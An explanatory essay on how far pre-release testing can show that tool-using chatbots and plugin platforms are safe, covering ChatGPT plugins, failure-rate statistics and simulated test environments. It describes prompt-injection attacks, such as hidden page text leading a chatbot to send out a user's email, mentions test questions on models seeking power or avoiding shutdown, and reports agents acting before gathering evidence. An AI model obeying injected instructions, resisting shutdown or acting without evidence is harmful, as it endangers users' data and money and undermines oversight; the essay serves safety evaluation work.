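# Judging the safety of tool-using chatbots before release: what testing can and cannot show

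## Tool-using chatbots, plugin platforms and what testing them involves

A tool-using chatbot is a language model product that can call outside software to fetch information or take actions for its user. The model itself produces only text. OpenAI explained in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that announced tools for ChatGPT, that text may contain useful instructions but another process has to carry them out. Tools supply that process. For example, a model that could only describe how to book a table can book one once it is connected to a restaurant's booking software. People usually call such a system an agent when it works through many steps on its own.

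A plugin is a tool that the chatbot can call, often built by a third party. The term also covers what companies later called connectors, apps, MCP servers and skills. The plugin platform consists of the chatbot, its plugins, the rules for admitting them, the permissions they get and the monitoring around them. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm on the platform, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or asking the user to confirm a purchase.

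Developers test these platforms before release and often cite the tests as grounds for opening them to the public. This means inferring how a platform will behave in public use from a limited number of sessions (a session is one conversation or task from start to finish) under conditions that the testers chose. Public use involves far more sessions, and the testers have no control over who the users and attackers are.

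### How a plugin call works

OpenAI opened its plugin platform on 23 March 2023 with plugins from twelve companies, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier. It also provided two of its own, a web browser and a code interpreter. To add a plugin, a developer needed two short documents and an API, which is a set of web addresses where a program accepts requests from other programs. The first document, the manifest, contained the plugin's name, a contact address, the type of login and two descriptions of what the plugin does, one for people and one for the model. The second, the API specification, listed the addresses the model could call and the data each one required.

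After a user switched on a plugin, OpenAI put the plugin's description into the conversation in a message hidden from the user, according to company documentation quoted in a developer forum thread, *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?* *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023), an academic analysis of the platform, describes the rest of the sequence. The user types a request. If the description suggests that the request needs the plugin, the model produces a call and fills in the data that the plugin's specification requires. The call goes to the developer's server, which runs whatever code the developer has put there and sends back a result. That result enters the conversation as more text, and the model uses it to write its answer. The user and the plugin don't interact directly, except for steps such as logging in. The call can also include details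 that the user did not type, such as the user's country and state.

*I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* (Willison, 2023), written the day after the launch, follows a plugin request through every stage. Willison connected ChatGPT to a public database on the website of his software project, Datasette, and asked which Datasette plugins were the most popular. The model wrote a database query for the five entries with the most stars on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The server returned five records of raw data, the first with 84 stars, and ChatGPT turned them into a numbered list with links. A label beside the answer marked the plugin as unverified. Apart from the API specification, the only guidance Willison gave the model was the description in the manifest, a paragraph of English. When the model kept trying a type of command that his database did not support,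 he repeatedly wrote the ban into that paragraph, with what he called increasing frustration.

The user's request, the developer's description and the returned result all reach the model as text in one stream. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a web page, email or tool result that the model treats as an instruction, although the user did not give it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarise a pancake recipe, and the page's author has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, to write every summary as a sea shanty. If the user gets a sea shanty, the injection has worked. The model has followed an instruction from the wrong person, though nothing has broken in the ordinary sense. The same mechanism does real harm if the instruction is to forward the user's latest email. Rickard, in *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification*, an early comment on the design, thought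 the manifest's description for the model was also a great vehicle for injection, and one that would be especially hard to find where several plugins worked in a chain.

### What OpenAI tested and what it limited

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. OpenAI said its staff and outside collaborators had red-teamed plugins before the launch. They found that a plugin released without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions or misuse the information sent to it. OpenAI said it was using the findings to design restrictions on risky behaviour and to show users more clearly when a plugin was in use.

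The findings establish that the attacks existed "without safeguards". The announcement gives no figures on how well the safeguards then worked against them. It does not report the number of sessions, a failure rate, or any result from repeating the attacks after the fixes.

OpenAI's browser plugin could make only GET requests, which ask a website for a page, so it could not buy or post anything by submitting forms. OpenAI wrote that this reduced certain risks but did not eliminate them. Some risk remained because a web address can itself carry data to whoever owns the site. The browser also ran on a service separate from the rest of OpenAI's infrastructure and showed the user which sites it had visited. The code interpreter ran programs in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet connection and a cap on resources. OpenAI conceded that this made the tool less useful but called it the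 right tradeoff to start with. OpenAI first gave access to a small number of developers from a waitlist and to some paying subscribers.

Third-party plugins worked under looser rules because their code ran on other people's machines. Iqbal and colleagues list OpenAI's requirements: encrypted connections, a login wherever the plugin acted for a user, and a confirmation step before any request that might change the user's data. The plugin's developer had to build the confirmation step, so an important safeguard depended on the party it was supposed to restrain. The three researchers judged the restrictions modest and the review process weak. By 6 June 2023, about eleven weeks after plugins launched with twelve partners, they could download the manifests of 268 plugins from the store.

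OpenAI said that it was going slowly because it wanted to study real-world use, a reason it has repeated in various forms since, and that the red-team findings had informed the decision. In *Our approach to AI safety*, from April 2023, the company wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it could not predict all the ways people would abuse its technology. *Language model safety and misuse*, OpenAI's earlier review of its first two years of giving developers access to its models, reports that misuse often took other forms than the company had feared most. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for the model behind the plugins, lists learning from deployment as one of the aims of deployment, alongside minimising risk.

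The argument is reasonable, but it limits what tests before release can show, because a developer who releases a product partly to find out how people will abuse it does not yet know. Such tests can support letting a small group start using the system while the developer monitors it. Whether the monitoring then justifies wider access depends on what a gradual rollout can prove.

### The objection in 2023

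Three weeks after the launch, the Financial Times published interviews with more than a dozen members of the red team for GPT-4. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI’s red team*, reported that OpenAI had hired 50 academics and experts to probe the model over six months, and that each had spent between 10 and 40 hours on it. If that range held for all 50, the total was between 500 and 2,000 hours. OpenAI paid most of those interviewed about $100 an hour. Many of the testers thought OpenAI had done a rigorous job, and Maarten Sap, who studies toxic output from language models, praised its work on overt toxicity, but the testers shared a concern about tools.

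One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, had shown why by giving GPT-4 plugins that supplied scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The system suggested a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon, then found a place that could make it. According to Murgia, the findings allowed OpenAI to keep such results out of the public version. A test of GPT-4 without the plugins would have missed the second step, which depended on them.

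Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and another member of the red team, made the objection more generally, saying that plugins risked a world in which humans were "out of the loop". He asked what would happen if a chatbot could post private information online, get into a bank account or send the police to someone's house. He called for much more robust safety evaluations "before we let AI wield the power of the internet". OpenAI responded in the article that it takes safety seriously, had tested plugins before launch and would update GPT-4 regularly as more people used it.

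OpenAI said that tests had taken place, but this left open Hendrycks's question of whether they were enough for what the system would now be able to do. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who had tested whether GPT-4 could aid crime, said from her work on operational tests of defence systems that things behave differently once they are in use in the real environment. She expected the risks to keep growing as more people used the technology.

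Some observers thought the launch of plugins changed little. In the 2023 post *GPT-4 Plugs In*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that developers with API access could already connect GPT-4 to any program, so most of the danger, if there was any, predated plugins. A commenter replied that OpenAI had also trained the model to use plugins well, which no user could do; another asked whether OpenAI had said so. In *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, Mowshowitz wrote that if such systems become much easier to set up and to trust, people will do a lot more of this and may get into "very bad habits". This seems the stronger consideration, because a plugin store may multiply the number of sessions even if it doesn't change the odds of failure in each one, and it brings in users who have never read an API specification.

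### From plugins to agents

Plugins have changed form several times since. OpenAI first turned them into Actions, which kept a similar structure inside GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that users could build. Connectors and apps followed, built on MCP (the Model Context Protocol), an open standard that lets software offer its tools to any compatible chatbot. Alpic's *In ChatGPT/Codex merge, OpenAI combines Apps and plugins, all based on MCP*, a software vendor's post, describes how OpenAI returned to the name "plugins" in July 2026, when it joined its directory of ChatGPT apps with the plugins of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI has set the standard retirement of GPTs for 11 December 2026. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin in late 2026 can bundle skills, which are written instructions for a kind of work, with apps that link the user's own accounts. ChatGPT can run a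 task on a schedule or start one when a document changes or somebody replies in a thread, so a session may begin without the user present. The plugins featured on OpenAI's developer page *Plugins* include two that control the Chrome browser and applications on a Mac, whereas the 2023 browser could only fetch pages. According to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, users have been able to choose since June 2026 whether connected apps ask permission always, before making changes, or only before important changes.

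### Kinds of test

Developers combine several kinds of pre-release test. A fixed test set is a list of tasks that testers prepare in advance and score the same way each time. It gives a failure rate, the share of sessions in which a defined harmful or unauthorised outcome occurs, which testers can compare across versions. Red-teamers look for failures deliberately, so the examples they find show little about how often ordinary users would meet the same problems. In a simulation, the chatbot works in a mock setting, such as an invented inbox or shop, where a wrong purchase spends no real money. In a variant called deployment simulation, testers replay the openings of real past conversations with a model that is not yet public. In an outside evaluation, people the developer does not employ do any of this work. In a limited release, a small, monitored group of users gets the system before everyone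 else. This is partly testing and partly real use, because the users' mail and money are real.

### Four things that "safe" can mean

Each of these tests addresses only some questions about a platform, and calling the platform "safe" tends to obscure which ones. OpenAI's 2023 announcement already distinguished some of the dangers: the model taking mistaken actions, people using the tools to defraud or mislead others, and plugins misusing the data they receive. It helps to distinguish four claims when judging the evidence.

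One safety claim is that the chatbot rarely fails in ordinary use. Even when the user means well, nobody interferes and the plugin is not malicious, things can go wrong. Within a day, Willison found that ChatGPT had a couple of times looked up the database and then given him invented answers. He suspected that it was silently cutting long results to fit and then making up what was missing, and he could not guarantee that better instructions would stop it. Failures of this sort are the easiest to measure, because testers can run many typical sessions and count the failures. The count is useful as long as the test sessions resemble the public's.

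A platform with an excellent record among ordinary users may still fail against the first person who attacks it, because an attacker deliberately picks the weakest spot and goes back to it. An attack can succeed even when every plugin works as advertised. *4 posts tagged “chatgpt-plugins”* (Willison, 2023) describes the first working attack of this kind that Willison had seen, in which one plugin fetched a web page, another fetched the user's email, and hidden instructions on the page caused the email to be sent out.

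Hendrycks's questions mostly concern a third claim, that no rare catastrophe will happen. A failure rate counts sessions, so an emptied bank account counts as much as a mistaken restaurant booking unless the testers record them separately. The outcomes that people fear most may also be too rare to turn up in a test of ordinary size. Frase's remark about growing use applies here, since a failure too rare to notice among a few thousand early users can happen regularly among the public.

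The last claim is that third-party plugins deserve trust. Iqbal and colleagues assume that plugins cannot be trusted implicitly, because unfamiliar developers write them, and add that bugs, poor privacy practice or vaguely defined interfaces can create the risks they found without any malice. OpenAI now asks more of developers than it did in 2023. The developer guidelines in its *Plugins* require a verified identity, descriptions that match what a tool does, and labels that mark each tool as read-only or as able to change or destroy something. Some plugins also carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which OpenAI awards after a review for quality, reliability and usefulness, but it tells organisations that the badge does not replace their own security review. The labels matter more, because ChatGPT can use them to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. But the developer supplies them, so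 if someone marks a tool that sends mail as read-only, the user may never be asked to confirm, unless OpenAI's reviewers notice the mistake first.

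## How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

When testers find no failures, the rarest failure they can rule out depends mainly on how many sessions they ran. The basic calculation assumes that test sessions resemble public ones, that one session's outcome doesn't affect another's, and that the testers notice every failure. All three assumptions often fail in practice, so the calculation gives a best case.

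### From a clean test to an upper bound

Let p be the failure rate. A single session ends without failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent sessions all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n sessions is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−np), so it depends on np, the expected number of failures. The chance of seeing at least one failure is about 63% when the expected number is one and 95% when it is three.

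The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when testers have seen no failures. They look for the rate p at which n sessions would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 2.996/n. This is the rule of three, which puts a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n independent trials with no failures. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) presented the rule to doctors in the Journal of the American Medical Association. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to apply it whenever a report lists no complications, and gave it for samples of more than 30 patients.

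Suppose a developer runs 10,000 trial sessions of a tool-using chatbot and none of them fails. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the public starts a million sessions a day, the test result is compatible with up to 300 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero. The bound means that if the failure rate were 0.03%, a test of this size would still find no failures about one time in twenty.

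A failure that occurs once in 10 million sessions has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million trials. A 95% chance of seeing it takes about 30 million trials, which is how many sessions the public runs in a month at a million a day. A developer could therefore test a million sessions, see no failure, and still very probably have one occur within a month of release.

The rule is less convenient once testing has turned up a failure. The upper bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure in n sessions and about 6.3/n after two. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule for this and warns that combining several bounds makes the result increasingly pessimistic. For example, adding separate bounds for five kinds of harm, all absent from the same 10,000 sessions, gives 0.15%. But because no session had any of the five, the upper bound on the chance of at least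 one occurring in a session is 0.03%.

### Repeated scenarios and missed failures

Testers rarely write 10,000 different scenarios. They may write 100, such as an invoice with a wrong total or a calendar invitation from a stranger, and produce 100 variants of each by changing names, dates and wording. If the chatbot handles all the variants of a scenario the same way, the 10,000 sessions contain only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 3%.

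Most cases fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians approximate the effective size of a clustered sample by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of variants per scenario and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 variants per scenario and a correlation of only 0.1, 10,000 sessions provide about as much information as 917 independent ones. Testers can't estimate r from a test with no failures, because the outcomes don't vary. They have to estimate it from earlier tests that had failures, or guess.

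Missed failures weaken the bound too. A grader, either a person or another model, reads each session and decides whether the harmful outcome occurred. If the grader catches a share s of real failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). Testers can estimate s by planting known failures among harmless sessions, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of failure they thought to plant. For OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) also separates the task of simulating enough conversations from that of auditing them sensitively enough.

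The table applies these corrections to the same 10,000 clean sessions, again assuming a million public sessions a day.

| Test conditions | 95% upper bound | Failures a day, up to |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sessions, grader catches every failure | 0.03% | 300 |
| Independent sessions, grader catches half | 0.06% | 600 |
| 100 variants of 100 scenarios, correlation 0.1, grader catches every failure | 0.33% | 3,300 |
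| The same variants, grader catches half | 0.65% | 6,500 |
| Variants of a scenario all behave alike, grader catches every failure | 3% | 30,000 |

Graders also raise false alarms, which become a burden in large tests. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000. In a test of 30 million sessions, it would raise about 30,000 false alarms. If the real failure rate is one in 10 million, people would have to pick out about three real failures from among them.

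### Aircraft software and test driving

Engineers ran into these limits decades ago with aircraft control software. Civil airliners were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out that this is not absurdly strict, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They were concerned that nobody could show that a system met the requirement.

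In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, working at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long it would take to observe a rare failure. They start from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, which gives the chance of at least one failure in n independent trials that each fail with probability p. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission has an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Engineers would have to run one copy for 1.1 million years on average, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten copies.

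Chatbots are easier to test in this respect because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If a session takes a minute, 10,000 copies can complete 30 million sessions in about 50 hours. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing could confirm very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs infrequently and that testers can run much faster than real time. They also noted that deciding whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. The hard part for a plugin platform is therefore likely to be inventing 30 million different, realistic sessions and judging how each one ended. Running the sessions also costs money, but it is possible.

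Developers also repair the faults they find, so the system they release differs from the one that failed. Reliability growth models use the whole history of failures and repairs to estimate how reliable the latest version will be. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Testing finds the frequent faults early, and the remaining ones take longer to find because they cause failures less often. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

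Butler and Finelli tried such a model on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to under 0.08% as testers removed bugs. They extrapolated that the program would meet the aircraft requirement once 23 bugs had been removed, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The models usually assume that each repair works. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, and that a long run without trouble afterwards seems to be the only way to be sure of a repair. A developer who retrains a chatbot after a failure has the same problem, because the failure-free sessions from before the retraining are, strictly speaking, from a different system.

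The argument reached a wider public through self-driving cars. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

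A perfect record over that distance would only set an upper limit on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected along the way, to estimate the rate to within 20%. That would take the same fleet about 400 years, and safer cars would need even longer. Testing for more frequent events is feasible, since a few million miles without a reported injury or crash would be enough to show a rate no worse than that of human drivers.

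Young (2020) disagreed in *Automated Driving System Safety*. Using data on real crashes, he concluded that fleets in the United States and China typically need only millions of miles to meet a "Vision Zero" criterion for fatal crashes with 95% confidence, though Sweden, where fatal crashes are rare, would need 1.9 billion. Much of the disagreement must come from the choice of criterion. Five million miles without a death leave an upper bound of 60 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 50 times the human rate, so mileage alone cannot show that quickly that a fleet is as safe as human drivers. Likewise, a claim that a chatbot passed a safety test with 95% confidence means little unless the developer states what failure rate the test ruled out.

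### What prior evidence can add

Besides the number of clean sessions, an observer knows something about how the developer designed the system, which faults it fixed and perhaps which similar products it released before. Bayesian statistics lets the observer state how plausible each failure rate was before the test and then revise this in light of the results. Littlewood and Strigini used it to work out how much such prior belief can contribute.

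They began with an observer who treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After a period t₀ without failure, this observer's probability that the system will run for a further period t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half. So after 10,000 clean sessions, there is an even chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean. At a million sessions a day, the public runs that many in about 14 minutes, and the chance of a whole day without failure is about 1%. Littlewood and Strigini called this starting point rather unrealistic, because engineers usually have some grounds for belief.

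They therefore asked what an observer must believe before testing to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has an even chance of running for a million. In one solution, the observer gives it a 46% chance before the test begins, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

A developer's record of safe products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about how reliable the developer's methods are, and all n previous products met their safety requirement, the expected chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. The formula applies only if the new product is of the same kind as the old ones. The record of a browser plugin that could only fetch pages is weak evidence about a plugin that operates a whole computer. Littlewood and Strigini thought that a good record and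 a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

Some statisticians favour strong prior beliefs, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that these are especially valuable when no failures have been seen, because supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results. It also warns that cautious 95% bounds may backfire when people use them in later decisions. In a December 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a co-author of a reply to Kalra and Paddock argued that nobody would develop a self-driving car without taking many precautions first, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. The co-author conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily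 on confidence beforehand. Both arguments depend on prior evidence, which a developer has to produce and defend.

For a plugin platform, the best prior evidence is probably a limit on what the chatbot can do. If the chatbot has no permission to send money, the developer has a reason to expect no fraudulent payments, regardless of how many sessions it has tested. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the software's surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. They cited the British nuclear industry, which relies on separate protective systems and whose guidelines never allow engineers to assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

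Two filters that each miss one dangerous call in 1,000 will together miss one in a million only if they fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini reported experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if their failures had been independent, partly because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the others. Two filters trained on similar examples of prompt injection may well miss many of the same attacks.

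### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting failures treats every clean session alike, though some came close to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses this difference. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. The paper calls the share of harmful answers the request's elicitation probability. Testers can measure it before anything has gone wrong in an ordinary test, either by sampling many answers to each request or, for one particular sentence, by reading off the probability that the model assigns to it.

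Jones and colleagues then convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep only the ten highest scores in the test, which belong to the riskiest requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions the top scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit that line and extend it to the number of requests they expect from the public.

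As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests the threshold for the riskiest 1% is an elicitation probability of one in a million, and for the riskiest 0.1% it is one in 10,000. The logarithm of the probability shrinks by a third when the requests become ten times rarer. Extending this trend by two more tenfold steps gives about 1.7% for the riskiest request in 100,000. Users would then send a request that fails about one time in 60, even though testing one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have shown no failures. If the testers had measured the threshold for the riskiest 0.1% as one in 100,000 instead, the forecast would have been about 0.03%. A tenfold error in a single measurement therefore changes the forecast about fiftyfold, and fitting the trend to ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not eliminate it.

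To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 requests and compared them with results from sets of up to 90,000. Forecasts for the riskiest single request were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. They came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they falsely reassure the developer. When the researchers used 1,000 requests to forecast the chance that at least one answer in the whole set would contain the target text, the average error was a factor of about 20.

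These results are useful for deciding where to look harder, but too rough to certify that something will not happen. Most of them also concern the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers counted any answer containing a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the riskiest request would succeed more often than not. In another experiment, they gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked multiple-choice questions about, for example, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points on the questions for which a developer needs the forecast, those where no instructions in the test had yet made the bad choice the more likely one.

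The method assumes that public requests come from the same source as test requests, and that the trend among the ten riskiest test requests continues to rarer, riskier ones. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of request, or attackers who adapt to the model. If a failure requires a combination of plugins that no test session included, the ten points won't reflect it and the line fitted to them won't predict it. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion also means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude, twice as many as in any forecast they checked, although they suggested that their forecasts could extend to billions of requests with only slightly more extrapolation.

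Sessions with tools take more work to test. A harmful payment can result from countless sequences of words and calls, so testers can't calculate its probability directly from the model as they can for one sentence. They would have to rerun the session many times, tools included. If the elicitation probability is one in 10,000, a hundred reruns will usually produce no harmful payments, and testers can't fit a line without values above zero.

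### Testing risky sessions more often

If failures are concentrated in certain sessions, testers can run more of those by using stratified sampling. They divide public use into groups, test each group separately and weight its failure rate by its share of public sessions. Suppose the harm is an unauthorised payment, and only 1% of sessions give the chatbot permission to spend money. If all 10,000 test sessions come from that group and none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03% within the group and 0.0003% overall. At a million sessions a day, the bound is three failures a day, compared with 300 if the test sessions had been drawn from all public use.

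The gain comes from knowing that no payment can happen in the other 99% of sessions. If that belief is wrong, for example because a plugin can charge a saved card without separate permission, the test has left nearly all public use unexamined. Testers who don't know this must test both groups. If they split the test sessions evenly, the ceiling for the ordinary group alone is about 594 failures a day, higher than the 300 from a plain random sample. Testers should also check each group's share of public use, because five times as many spending sessions would mean five times the ceiling.

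Importance sampling applies the same correction to single sessions. Testers make a risky type of session more common than it is in public use, then weight each failure by the session's probability in public use divided by its probability in the test. If one public session in 10,000 contains a hostile instruction, but half of the 10,000 test sessions do, each hostile session gets a weight of 1/5,000. If 20 of them fail, the raw failure rate is 0.2%. At a million public sessions a day, that rate would suggest 2,000 failures a day, while the corrected estimate is 0.4.

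But ordinary sessions, which the test made rarer, have a weight of about two. A single failure among them would add 200 failures a day to the estimate, far outweighing anything learned from the hostile sessions. The correction also doesn't work if the test leaves out a type of session that can fail in public use, because weighting can't account for failures that had no chance to occur in the test.

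Jones and colleagues leave another use of importance sampling for future work. Testers could steer the model's answers towards wording typical of harmful ones and correct for the steering, so that they need fewer samples to measure small elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues also compare their forecasts with searching directly for inputs that cause a failure. Such a search can find failures too rare to matter, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong inputs.

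Testers can't weight red-team results in this way, because nobody knows how likely a red-teamer is to find a given attack, or how likely the public is to produce it. The example above assumed that one session in 10,000 was hostile. If an attack is rewarding and people share it, that rate could rise to one in 100, which would increase failures from 0.4 to 40 a day with no change in the chatbot.

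## How test environments differ from real use

The calculations so far have assumed that test sessions resemble public ones. How closely they do depends largely on what the chatbot is connected to during testing. Testers can have another language model imitate the tools, build a closed copy of an inbox or a shop, or use real services. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 sets of safety tests for agents and classed 34 as sandboxes, four as containers in which real tools run, one as live and one as imitated by a model.

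### Tools imitated by a language model

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, a test environment that imitates tools, so it needs no working ones. When the chatbot under test calls a tool, GPT-4 reads the call and writes a result that the real tool might have returned. The chatbot then carries on as though it had sent the email or made the payment, and another model judges whether anything went wrong. According to Li and colleagues, ToolEmu covers 311 tools in 144 test cases, and takes about 15 minutes where a real sandbox would take about eight hours.

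Human judges confirmed that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would be risks in the real world. The safest agent failed in 23.9% of test cases. If the same share of its failures was realistic, its failure rate would be about 16%. This estimate excludes false alarms but still misses any failures that the simulated tools concealed.

More recent models are still poor at simulating tools. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 400 tool calls from 167 simulated environments. For each call, the model received the tool's code and a full record of the environment's state before the call, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change the call would make. The models predicted the resulting state correctly 99% to 100% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something.

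The chatbot under test cannot see many of these errors. Liu and colleagues looked at calls that made at least three changes and left the imitated environment in the wrong state. For four of the models, the reply to the call was still exactly right in 50% to 64% of these cases. Suppose an imitated shop confirms a refund but fails to record it. The chatbot looks up the order, finds no refund and issues another, so the testers count a failure that the real shop would not have caused. The opposite error is worse for a safety claim. If cancelling an order in the real shop also cancels a warranty, and the imitation leaves that out, the testers will miss the harm.

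This experiment's scoring was strict, requiring an exact match even for details such as timestamps that no model could have predicted. The models also ran with their reasoning modes switched off. But they had help that a model imitating a third-party plugin would usually lack, because the plugin's code sits on its developer's server.

Testers can write ordinary programs that copy how real tools behave. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a set of tests built around personal applications, checked such programs against 50 recorded interactions with 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app. Half of the recorded interactions had failed. The programs' replies scored roughly three times as high on similarity to the real ones as replies from a simulation based only on the tools' documentation. That simulation tended to return generic error messages. Realistic errors are important because a chatbot that misreads one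 may repeat a payment that has already gone through. However, the programs began each comparison from a starting state reconstructed from the real recording. Testers inventing a new session have no such recording and must guess what a user's account looks like.

### Sandboxes with simulated users

A stateful sandbox keeps its records in ordinary software, so an order that the chatbot cancels stays cancelled. One example, AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024), has 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and office work, and 629 security tests that plant hostile instructions in the data the chatbot reads. A program checks the records to see whether the chatbot completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's.

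Counting both completed tasks and successful attacks is useful because a chatbot can be perfectly safe by doing nothing. In AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed 69% of its tasks without an attack and 50% under attack. A count of successful attacks would not show that drop. Li and colleagues found that 24 of their 40 sets of tests measured only safety, so those tests can't distinguish a careful chatbot from one that refuses everything.

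Another sandbox, tau-bench (Yao and colleagues, 2024), tests customer service agents for an airline and a shop, and adds a customer played by a language model. The agent looks things up and changes bookings or orders, and a program compares the final database with the expected one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer with people. The study recruited 451 participants for 165 tasks, kept the agent the same, and also ran 31 language models as customers.

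The agent completed tasks correctly 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Simulated customers were more polite and volunteered more information. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, so the agent has to find out the rest or guess.

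Making simulated customers more lifelike is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write new instructions for one model, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The human figures also have limits, because the participants were mostly English speakers in the United States, and they were playing customers with none of their own money at stake. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. For a plugin platform, the second step would show how much to correct the failure rate from the larger test.

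Even in a sandbox, test results can depend on whether the model has to act. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simulated financial setting to distinguish what a model says from the violations it attempts and those that take effect. An audit of text alone covers only what the model says. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared judging with acting, using 656 cases they wrote in fields such as customer service, healthcare and smart-home control. Some cases only ask the model whether a proposed action should go ahead. In others, the agent has to investigate and then act or hold back. When three combinations of model and software faced the same cases in both forms, they made the right judgement at least 95% of the time but handled the case correctly from start to finish at most 52% of the time.

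The agents usually went wrong before acting. When they acted in cases that called for a single action, they did so before gathering the required evidence in 37% to 67% of sessions. Once the evidence was complete, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time. When Lin and colleagues removed a decisive record from 43 cases and ran them with three agents, the agents still acted in about half of the sessions. A test that gives the model all the facts and asks for a verdict would miss this kind of failure.

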